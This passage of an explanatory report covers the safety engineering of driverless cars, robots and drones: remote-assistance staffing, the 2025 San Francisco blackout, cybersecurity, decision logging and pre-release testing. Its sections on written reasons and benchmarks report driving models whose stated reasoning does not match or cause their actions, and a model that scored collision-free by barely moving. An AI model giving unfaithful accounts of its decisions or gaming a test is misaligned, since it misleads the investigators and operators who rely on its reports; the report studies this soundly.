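The car was already acting correctly, and asking a person led it to make a mistake. The companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office argues that this case casts doubt on that claim. The claim is more believable when the car can check the advice itself. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. But if the car asks what something is because it isn't sure, it has much less basis for rejecting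 the answer.

It could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

That chance is far too high to drive past children. If a second agent independently answers "No" as well, the chance falls to about 2.4%, but two people looking at the same unclear image can easily make the same mistake. The car could also wait for the bus to leave. A wrong "Yes" would delay the car by a minute or so, while a wrong "No" could kill a child, so an answer that lets a car move should need stronger support than one that keeps it still.

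### Staffing for a normal day and a bad one

Remote assistance is economical because cars usually ask at different times. The average number of busy agents is

vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × minutes per request / 60.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 human agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help, so the request rate below is a guess. If all 3,000 cars are on the road and each makes one request an hour that takes half a minute, an average of 25 agents are busy and 45 are free, so cars rarely have to wait.

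Suppose a power failure affects 800 of the cars. Each reaches a dark traffic light after two minutes of driving and requests confirmation before crossing.

| | Requests per minute if nobody waits | Agents needed | Typical wait with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 50 | 25 | Almost none |
| 800 cars ask at every dark light | 357 | 178 | About 5 minutes |
| 800 cars ask at one dark light in ten | 76 | 38 | Almost none |

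In the second case, the other 2,200 cars keep about 18 agents busy. The remaining 52 can give 104 answers a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets one every 7.7 minutes. Each car drives for two of those minutes, waits for just over five and spends half a minute getting its answer. At any moment, about 590 of the 800 cars are stopped at junctions.

Hiring enough people for this would mean paying more than 100 extra agents to sit idle on most days. Making the cars request help less often is cheaper, but then they all act without human help at the same time. If their software handles dark traffic lights wrongly, many cars will make the same mistake.

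### The San Francisco power failure

Something close to this example happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo designs its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent and wait for the reply.

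The cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests surged and agents fell behind, leaving some cars standing at junctions. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that all the reported locations were clear.

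Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The company also logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, though ordinary traffic caused some of them. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably because it counts each stop as a separate vehicle. It also reports that crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

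For a single car, waiting for confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights have lost power is a cautious choice. Waymo adopted this practice when its fleet was smaller, and it had worked in smaller outages. With hundreds of cars, the practice created a new hazard. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing one could depend on moving another first. A method that treats every car as independent can't handle these dependencies well.

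The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and extra agents can't help a car that can't reach them. Waymo designs its cars to pull over when they lose the connection, but that rule doesn't cover a car that is connected when no agent is free to answer. Each question therefore needs a time limit and a next step, such as moving to the kerb after 30 seconds without an answer.

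Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there send questions less often. Operators can also match the number of cars to the number of remote staff. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service or bring in more staff. In the example above, 52 agents could support about 260 of the 800 cars without a queue, so the operator would have to park the other 540, preferably before a queue formed.

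A blackout marker helps only with blackouts. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that operators can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants operators to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. An earthquake could block roads and cut both power and the network at once, so a convincing demonstration would have to start with every car needing help and no one able to respond.

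## Protecting the system from interference and recording its decisions

When a car queries a remote agent about whether a school bus is loading, the reply can be wrong because the agent made a mistake, as happened in Austin, or because someone else sent it. Safety layers, plan checkers and geofences also depend on data that an intruder might alter. After an accident, investigators need to know what that data was and whether anyone had changed it.

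### From the sensors to the motors

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands enter a part of the system that should check them before accepting them. Al-Refai and colleagues place these boundaries at sensors, onboard computers, outside networks, cloud services, software tools and the modules that drive the motors. Misleading signals or text in the surroundings can steer some model-driven systems, so protection has to begin at the sensors.

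The main defence against false signals is to compare sensors that work in different ways. Suppose a drone's satellite receiver reports that the drone moved 45 metres in the last second, while its airspeed and motion sensors measure 15 metres, give or take two. The drone should stop relying on the satellite position until the readings agree again. A second satellite receiver would add little protection, because both could pick up the same false signal.

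On the machine's internal network, a sender can attach an authentication code to each message, calculated from the message, a secret key and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. Someone guessing a 32-bit code has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right on each attempt. The counter lets the receiver reject old messages. But the code shows only who sent the message. A planner with a valid key can authenticate a dangerous command, so the safety layer still has to check it.

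Manufacturers sign software updates digitally so that the machine can check where a file came from and that nobody has altered it. The machine should also refuse older versions, since they may contain flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed. With a learned planner, the signature has to cover the model's weights and the safety layer's settings as well as the program code. If someone changed the car's guaranteed deceleration from 4 to 8 m/s² in a settings file, the safety layer would calculate half the true braking distance.

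Hardware attestation lets another computer check which software a machine has loaded. A security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), starts from a fixed value and updates it as each component loads:

new value = H(old value, component).

H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Changing any component or the loading order changes the final value. The operator's server sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the final value. The server then compares the final value with the one for the approved software. If they differ, the operator can keep the car in the depot. A match shows that the approved software loaded, but not that it drives well.

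Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs, which limits the damage if these defences fail. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend it for an agent's tools and motor commands. For example, a household robot's language model needs functions such as "move" and "grasp", but not the ability to raise its own speed limit, install software or unlock the front door. Some designs treat the reasoning model as untrusted and have a separate component authorise each action. Al-Refai and colleagues rate these designs highly for safety, accountability and security, but warn that they add complexity and can restrict flexible tool use.

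### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan but not the United States. The manufacturer must first show that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning processes for finding and treating risks during development, production and use. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, including those from suppliers, build in protections and test them. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks, respond to them and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The vehicles must also provide data for investigating attacks.

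The regulation leaves the engineering method largely open, and many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434. Under this standard, engineers list what needs protection, work out how an attack could cause harm, and rate the impact of that harm on safety, finances, operation and privacy. They trace the possible routes of attack and rate how feasible each is. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. A forged braking command might score 5 if someone could send it remotely with ordinary equipment, and 2 if sending it took specialised tools and weeks of access to the car.

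This resembles the hazard analysis for malfunctions, with the feasibility of an attack in place of exposure. But a security assessment goes out of date faster, because an attack can become feasible as soon as someone publishes a new tool, while exposure, such as the share of time a car spends near pedestrians, changes slowly.

Robots have no equivalent approval scheme. Factories often follow IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. The Cyber Resilience Act will add security duties for most connected products sold in the EU, including household robots, from December 2027.

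The rules for drones are more scattered. European and American rules require many drones to broadcast their identity and position, which helps the police find a pilot but does not authenticate the pilot's commands. Aviation authorities can also ask for security evidence when they approve a higher-risk operation or design.

### Defences that fail together

Al-Refai and colleagues found that researchers usually test attacks on perception, positioning, networks and models separately, although an attacker could combine them. The separate results can be misleading because each defence relies on others, and a test of one normally assumes that the others are working. For example, comparing sensor readings works only if they arrive unaltered, and authenticating them works only if the computer holding the key is running approved software.

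Suppose a monitor compares two sensors and catches 99% of false readings when only one sensor is affected, but none when both are wrong in the same way. If one attack in ten affects both sensors in the same way, the monitor will miss 10.9% of attacks, about 11 times the 1% that a test with only one affected sensor would suggest.

A defence can also remove something that a fallback needs. For example, a drone that has rejected its satellite position as false can't rely on hovering or flying home if it then loses its radio link. The drone could pass separate tests for bad positioning and a lost link without facing both at once.

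Five boundaries can fail in 31 combinations, 26 of which involve more than one boundary. Few teams can test every combination thoroughly, especially as each can happen in many ways. Teams could start with the pairs in which one defence or fallback depends on another.

### The record an investigator needs

Suppose the household robot has started the microwave with a fork inside. A useful record of that decision might look like this:

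| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the robot perceive? | Camera images from 18:42:07; objects found: plate, food |
| Which software decided? | Fingerprints of the planner, motion model and rule file |
| Which limits did it check? | Arm speed: passed. Distance to people: passed. No metal in microwave: passed, no metal listed |
| What did it command, and what happened? | "Start" at 18:42:09; microwave running at 18:42:10 |
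| Who approved it? | Resident asked for the food to be warmed; robot did not ask for confirmation |

The fork is visible in the images but missing from the list of objects, so an investigator can tell that the rule existed and that the checker applied it to an incomplete list. Without the list, a missing rule could appear to have caused the accident.

Al-Refai and colleagues would also record whether the component that acted had authenticated itself. They point out that the vehicle rules require traceability without specifying how to connect perception, reasoning, action and human approval in one record. When a remote assistant is consulted, that record should include the question, the images the assistant received and the answer.

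Limited storage makes it hard for a car to keep all its data. If its sensors produce 50 megabytes a second after compression, an hour takes 180 gigabytes. Ten decision records a second, at two kilobytes each, take only 72 megabytes an hour. The car could keep every decision record and overwrite the sensor data after two minutes unless something triggers a save. Collisions should trigger a save, and so should safety-layer interventions and answers from remote assistants. The Waymo car that passed the school bus hit nothing, so a collision trigger alone would not have saved its sensor data.

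The record also has to reveal tampering. Software can chain its entries with the same kind of hash calculation that a TPM uses, and send the latest value to an outside body every minute. If someone edits an entry, the values no longer match the ones already sent. But the chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, and it doesn't ensure that officials see the record, which was a problem after the Cruise crash.

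In a home, these records contain pictures of the residents. Qi and colleagues recommend removing personal information where necessary, but blurring a person could hide evidence of where they were looking. Encrypting the original images would preserve more evidence, and the images could be deleted after a short period unless there is an incident.

### What today's recorders keep

| Recorder | What it keeps | Main gap for a learned planner |
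|---|---|---|
| Car crash recorder | Speed, braking and similar data for seconds around a crash | What the software perceived and why it acted |
| UN log for automated lane keeping | When the system switched on or off, requested a takeover or began an emergency manoeuvre; software version | The scene and the options considered |
| Airliner recorders | At least 25 hours of flight data, plus cockpit sound | The internal workings of any learned software |
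| Typical small-drone log | Position, movement, battery and commands | Often images and the planner's choices; may not survive a crash |
| Typical industrial robot log | Faults, stops and program changes | What the robot perceived before an ordinary movement |

American rules for crash recorders in cars have traditionally covered the five seconds before a crash, and a 2024 rule lengthens this to 20 seconds for future cars. That would cover most braking decisions, but the recording still wouldn't have to show what the car had detected. Airliner recorders are a better model because they survive crashes and capture the crew's conversation, which is often evidence of what the pilots believed.

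Driverless car companies record far more data than the crash recorder required by law. Investigators could reconstruct the Cruise crash to hundredths of a second, but they relied on the company's data. For robots, the Machinery Regulation will require some machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on the safety-related decisions their safety software makes and to keep it for a year. This requirement may not cover a vision-language-action model (VLA) whose weights stay fixed after sale, or choices the planner makes outside the safety software.

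### Highlighted objects

Even a complete log doesn't show why a learned planner turned its inputs into a particular command. To find out, developers often use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the decision most. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites checks in which many saliency maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Randomising the weights erases what the network has learned, so those maps can't have depended on it.

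Another common method uses attention, the weights by which a neural network combines information from different parts of its input. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) warns that attention may not match the evidence a driving model actually uses. To measure the mismatch, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, ran a learned planner called PlanT 2.0 through more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed each object in turn, reran the planner and calculated

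*R* = max(change in speed / 2 m/s, change in path / 1.5 m).

An object counted as relevant if *R* was greater than 1. For example, if removing a slow car ahead raised the planned speed from 6 to 11 m/s, *R* would be at least 2.5. This is a counterfactual test because it shows what the planner would have done without the object.

On a straight single-lane road with one relevant object, the attention method that found the largest share of relevant objects identified it 98.3% of the time. On multi-lane roads and at intersections, when two objects were relevant, it found slightly under half of them. Under a stricter setting meant to reduce false alarms, when attention highlighted one object on a straight road, that object was relevant only about a quarter of the time. In one intersection scene, attention highlighted the car directly ahead, which was leaving, and missed the car crossing PlanT's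 path.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez chose thresholds of 2 m/s and 1.5 metres because listing the same objects in a different order could also change the plan. Reordering changed it by more than those amounts in about 1% of cases. To replay a decision, an investigator therefore needs the exact input, including the order of the objects, and any random numbers the model used.

Removing objects one at a time can also miss relevant objects. If two pedestrians are crossing side by side, the car still brakes for one when the other is removed, so the test counts neither as relevant. Testing pairs would solve this, but 20 objects make 190 pairs to test.

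Editing a camera image can change a model's decision even if the removed content did not affect it. *SPHINX* (2026) tests its heatmaps by masking the highlighted areas and rerunning the driving model, and concludes that the heatmaps capture the causes of the model's behaviour. The test covers only one sequence of 13 frames, which is weak evidence, and the model may also react to the mask itself. Removing an object realistically, by filling in the background and erasing its shadow, is a more convincing test.

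### Written reasons

Some driving VLAs write a reason before they produce a path, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". This text explains the car's behavior to an investigator only if the car does what the text describes and the stated reason is what caused that action.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested both. They compared the stated direction, left or right, with the side on which the path ended. They also rewrote the decision in the text, kept the images the same and measured how far the path moved. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing the text. The table gives the remaining effect as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras.

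| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes (89%) | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes (49%) | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) | 19% |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but rewriting the decision in the text had less effect on the path than deleting the text, where the effect reached 26%. The text and the path probably both follow from the same inputs, so the text can describe the movement without causing it. In Alpamayo-1.5, the text had more influence on the path but indicated left or right no more accurately than chance. Some of those mismatches may be less serious than they sound, because a vehicle that steers slightly left on a road that bends right could still end up to the right of where it started.

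A car can drive well even if changing its model's written reasons has little effect on its driving. If someone changes the text to "accelerate" while the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text. But if the model can safely ignore its written reasons, they don't reliably explain what it did, and a plan checker that reads only the text can't reliably check what the car will do.

Manalu and colleagues also used realistic edits to remove the objects that the models had cited. The new text no longer mentioned the missing objects, but the path didn't always follow it. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from a nudge right to a nudge left but produced nearly the same path.

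A driving model's written reasoning can leave out the actual cause of its decision. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models with different inputs and scored their plans out of 100 in simulation. A model with images, written reasoning and a text description of the car's speed, recent movement and route scored 92.4. Replacing the decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one barely changed the score, to 92.2. A model with only the text description scored 92.5, while one with images and reasoning but no description scored 79.2.

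These scores cover only three seconds of driving, and recent movement is a good guide to the next three seconds. The model might need the images more in longer or more unusual scenes. Still, in another test, Song and colleagues reversed the sideways part of the car's recent movement. In every output they inspected, the model wrote a correct argument for one direction and planned a path in the other. An investigator who read only the argument would look for the cause in the wrong place.

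Developers can train models to give more consistent reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves the action from reasoning that faithfully reflects how the model chose that action. They check five links, including whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description and the movement fits the stated decision.

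A faithful explanation must pass all five, but an unfaithful one can pass too, because a model can choose its action first and then write a consistent explanation. Training against a critic that scores such links could therefore make explanations more persuasive without making them more faithful. Foutter and colleagues report that their training raised their faithfulness measure by 4% and 18% over two other methods. The trained model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to edited versions of rare scenes, which is better evidence because it tests what the model does when the supposed cause changes.

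Qi and colleagues warn that unfaithful explanations can make people trust a system too much. Investigators should keep a model's written reasons, but treat them as one more output to test. In the microwave example, they could load the recorded software, add the fork to the list of objects and run the decision again. If the checker now rejects the plan, the fork's absence from the list explains why the plan was approved. If the checker still approves it, the rule or the checker is also at fault, and better object detection alone would not have prevented the fire.

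## Testing before release

Rerunning the microwave decision with the fork added tests a fault that an accident has already revealed. Before release, developers have to find faults that haven't hurt anyone yet and estimate how often the remaining faults will hurt someone. Testers look for faults by choosing the hardest situations they can think of, but to estimate how often a machine will fail in use, they need situations in the same proportions as the machine will meet them. A car that fails 5% of very hard scenarios could be safer than a human driver or much more dangerous, depending on how often those scenarios occur.

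### From components to public roads

Suppose a developer has retrained a driverless car to recognise closed freeway lanes. Engineers start with component tests. They might run the perception module on 10,000 labelled images of road works and find that it misses 1% of the cones. This kind of test uses few resources and shows which part needs work, but not whether the car copes with a missed cone. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing* that agentic systems often fail because of how the planner, memory, tools and people interact. The whole system can therefore be unsafe even if every part tests well.

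Next, the engineers replay recorded drives and check the path the new software plans at each moment. The sensor data is real, including glare and dirt on the lens. But the software's choices have no effect on the recording, so engineers call this open-loop testing. If the software steers towards the closed lane, the next image still comes from a car that stayed in the open one. The test can't show whether the car would have corrected itself or hit a worker.

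In closed-loop simulation, each action changes what the software receives next, so a small steering error can grow or disappear as it would on a road. A team can simulate thousands of lane closures overnight without endangering anyone, and can count near misses, which are more common than collisions. Time to collision is the time until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction. *Senna-2* (2026) tests a driving model in 256 reconstructed scenes and measures the share in which this time stays above one or two seconds. The accuracy of such results depends on how closely the simulated cones, tyres and drivers match real ones.

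Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the car's real computer to simulated sensors. It can show whether the computer takes longer than the simulation allowed, which could make the car brake too late. Simulation alone can miss this delay because it can pause while the planner computes. Engineers can also unplug a sensor or overheat the computer to see what happens. Because the sensor signals are artificial, this stage won't reveal problems such as rain on a real lens hiding traffic cones.

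On a closed course, the whole car drives on real tyres among dummies and foam obstacles. Teams test robots in a fenced cell with an instrumented dummy hand, and fly drones over empty ground. These tests can show, for example, that a car's brakes are weaker than the simulation assumed. But each run takes time to set up, so a team may test only 50 lane closures, all laid out by its own staff.

Finally, the car drives on public roads with a safety driver who can take over. There it meets closures that nobody on the team designed. When the safety driver takes over, though, the team never sees what the car would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same problem with monitors that brake automatically. A safe stop doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate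 what would have happened otherwise, and the result depends on how they assume other drivers would have reacted.

Salako and Muhammad also show that an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion if a log records that a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

### Choosing scenarios and looking for rare failures

Testers can't try every lane closure. If they describe each one by eight conditions, such as weather, light and type of barrier, and each condition has four possible values, there are 65,536 combinations. 32 carefully chosen scenarios can include every pair of values from different conditions. This is a good start because one or two conditions are enough to trigger many faults. But any three conditions have 64 combinations of values, so 32 scenarios miss at least half of them. A car that fails only with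 low sun, a wet road and orange barrels could easily pass all 32.

Search software can look for such failures. It changes a simulated scene a little at a time, perhaps by lowering the sun or moving a barrel, and keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a crash. It can find failures quickly, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Importance sampling can estimate how often a system fails in a known type of rare situation. Suppose one freeway trip in 10,000 includes a closure without advance signs, and the car mishandles 2% of these. Testers who simulated random trips would need 500,000 on average to see one failure. If they instead put such a closure in half of 1,000 simulated trips, they would see about ten failures in 500 closures. They would then multiply the 2% failure rate by the real frequency of one in 10,000, which gives two failures per million trips.

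This method greatly reduces the testing needed, but its estimate is accurate only if testers know how often each situation really occurs. If unsigned road closures occur on one trip in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low. It also leaves out failures in situations the testers didn't think to include.

Fault injection means deliberately breaking something to see how the system responds. Engineers can freeze a camera image, delay a message or give the planner a wrong order. In the simulated missions that Tsai and Hariri used to test safety layers, the faults ranged from grazing the edge of a restricted area to driving through it. They triggered the faults near where they would do the most harm. This is better than triggering them at random, because a wrong turn on an empty road may have no consequences.

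Fault injection measures what happens after a fault, so engineers need another source for how often the fault occurs. Suppose they estimate from other data that a planner gives a dangerous order once in 1,000 trips, and find through fault injection that the car acts on 15% of those orders. The car would then carry out a dangerous order about once in 6,700 trips.

### Task success and safety side by side

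A machine can do well at its task while breaking safety rules, so a useful test reports both task performance and safety violations. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports both for a driving model trained with help from a vision-language model, and *α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) does so for language models that plan drone missions.

| Test | Task result | Safety result |
|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL on unfamiliar simulated routes | Succeeded in 50% of runs | 0.20 collisions per run, at an average of 0.69 km/h |
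| Simulated car with faulty orders, no monitor (Tsai and Hariri) | Completed 44% of missions | Entered a restricted area in 31% of runs |
| Same car with a mission-level monitor | Completed 73% of missions | Entered a restricted area in 15% of runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in α³-Bench | Task score 1.000 out of 1 | Safety score 0.880 out of 1 |
| Qwen3-Max in α³-Bench | Task score 1.000 out of 1 | Safety score 1.000 out of 1 |

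DriveVLM-RL collided 0.20 times per run, or about twice per mile, since its average run covered only 150 metres. An older model, VLM-RL, collided less often, at 0.13 times per run, but at higher speed. Its average impact was at 4.59 km/h, about walking pace, whereas DriveVLM-RL had slowed almost to a stop before hitting anything. VLM-RL's average impact therefore involved about 44 times as much energy. Which model looks safer depends on whether collisions are compared by number or by speed.

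Tsai and Hariri's mission-level monitor helps because it predicts whether the car can still complete its mission within the rules. The 108 runs for each method used only three random seeds and three layouts of the required checkpoints, so they are less varied than 108 independent runs would be. The car also entered a restricted area in 15% of runs, which would be far too often for a real road closure.

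For the drone models, the safety score starts at 1. It loses 0.5 each for entering a no-fly zone or flying too close to another drone, and 0.25 each for breaking the altitude limits or nearly emptying the battery. Claude Haiku 4.5's average of 0.880 could therefore mean that it entered a no-fly zone in 24% of missions or broke an altitude limit in 48%, and an operator would need to know which. Safety also makes up only 20% of the benchmark's combined score, so a drone that enters a no-fly zone but otherwise flies a perfect mission still scores 0.90.

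A larger problem is that each model writes the whole mission as a dialogue, including the operator's replies and the drone's final state, so no real drone or flight simulator determines where the drone would have gone. A model that always wrote down a safe altitude would get the maximum score for altitude, whether or not it could keep a drone there. Ferrag and colleagues leave the transfer from simulation to real flight for future work. Their benchmark can expose a model that breaks flight rules even in a written mission, but a high score is weak evidence that a drone would be safe.

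### When a good score means little

A driving model can avoid collisions in a test by barely moving. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested driving models on recordings from a real vehicle. One model, LAW, got a perfect collision-free score this way, and the paper calls that score uninformative. Further training made LAW move more, but it still braked unnecessarily in every comparison scene.

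Another model, AutoVLA, had its collision-free rate rise from 55.9% to 74% after further training, but its rate of unnecessary braking also rose, to 12.8%. If real hazards are rare, the harm from unnecessary braking could outweigh the benefit of fewer collisions, as with a safety layer's false alarms.

Combined scores can hide the same kind of trade-off. In the CARLA simulator, the usual driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, and hitting a pedestrian halves the score. A car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian gets 50 out of 100, the same as a car that stops safely halfway. Reporting the parts separately is more informative. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) does this, and its best model completed 6.6% more of the route than the original and scored 19.2%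 better on violations.

Open-loop scores can be misleading even when they measure collisions. *VLGA* (2026) describes a driving VLA whose planned paths hit something within three seconds in 0.18% of cases on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. But in closed-loop simulation, the same design averaged 53% across individual driving skills. A model can do well on nuScenes just by continuing the car's recent movement, so testers may withhold the car's speed and recent path, though a real car would have that information.

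Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, note that question-and-answer benchmarks usually check whether a model describes a traffic scene correctly, not whether it brakes or yields when it should. They also found that simply adding a vision-language model's summary of each scene to a path planner did not make the planned paths more accurate. Similarly, benchmarks of whether a robot refuses dangerous requests don't test how safely it moves.

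Scores are also less informative when test questions end up in a model's training data. Ferrag and colleagues published their dataset, so other researchers can check their work, but developers can also train on it, perhaps without realising. A developer needs some scenarios that the training team has never had access to, and has to replace them once engineers start fixing the failures they reveal.

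### Checking the simulator

Developers can measure how realistic a simulation is by running the same trials in simulation and reality. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. The team repeats 100 of them with a real robot, which succeeds 78 times, compared with 88 in the matching simulations. The simulation overestimates the success rate by about ten percentage points, so the team lowers its estimate from 90% to 80%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops a method that combines a few real trials with many simulated ones and still gives a valid margin of error.

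This helps only if the simulation predicts which real trials will fail. If the real and simulated results each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). That is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the team would get a less noisy estimate from the real trials alone. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, reports that one such method saved up to a quarter of the real trials when the correlation was high and none when it was near zero.

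The correction is also an average, so it does little for rare accidents. A hundred paired trials probably won't include an event that happens once in 10,000 trials, and the simulation could be completely wrong about it.

A simulator's simplifications can affect training as well as testing. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* compares two versions of the ReCogDrive model, one trained further in closed-loop simulation and the other on recorded scenes. The full paths planned by the closed-loop version were collision-free in 53.4% of cases, compared with 76.5% for the other version. This may be because the closed-loop simulation carried out only the first point of each path, so the later points could be poor without causing a simulated crash. A real car that followed more of the path could hit something.

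### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want a machine this unreliable to have little chance of passing, so they choose a confidence level *C* and require

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the number of trials needed is

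*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*p*.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so testers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Needed without a failure | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| A robot fails in at most 1% of trials | 300 trials | 25 hours at five minutes each |
| A drone has at most one accident per million flight hours | 3 million hours | 8 years with 100 drones flying ten hours a day |
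| A car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years with 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |

The figures for cars come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, which used the 2013 death rate on American roads as its benchmark. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths during the test, and one death raises it to about 435 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would fall short of even the 275 million. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

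The 95% means that a machine with exactly the stated failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing, not that the machine has a 95% chance of being safe enough. If 20 developers each tested a robot that failed 1% of the time, on average one of the 20 would pass.

Small tests leave a lot of doubt about how often a robot will fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that a robot with no failures in 20 trials could have a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and one with none in 50 trials could have a rate as high as 5.8%. A team comparing two robots needs about 200 trials of each to have a good chance of telling an 80% success rate from a 90% one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

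The formula also requires independent trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies this kind of calculation to learned controllers, resets its simulator to a new random state before every run for this reason. Real trials often share the same room, operator and lighting. If a robot picks up 30 objects ten times each, it completes 300 trials with only 30 objects. For a claim about new objects, the relevant number is closer to 30, so the failure rate could be about 10% instead of 1%. A car that drives the same route every day encounters few new hazards, however many miles it covers.

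### After a software update or a move

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that a test result supports a claim only about the version of the software tested. Retraining a neural network to recognise lane closures could make it worse at noticing cyclists, because retraining changes weights that the network also uses for other tasks. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would need more than two and a half years on a single version to reach 275 million miles, and developers update their software far more often than that. Yet of the 262 papers on validating agentic systems that Mirto and colleagues classified, only 14 dealt mainly with whether the evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 on behaviour.

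A car's accident rate can change in a new city even if its software stays the same. Suppose a car mishandles one in every 10,000 tram crossings. It will fail once every 10 million miles in a city where it meets a crossing every 1,000 miles, but once every 10,000 miles in a city where it meets one every mile.

Discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful, though. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. In their invented example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then count as about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. If the car instead moved to a city with many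 more trams, the assessor would have no good reason to be 90% sure that the new city was no more dangerous. The method doesn't yet cover software changes.

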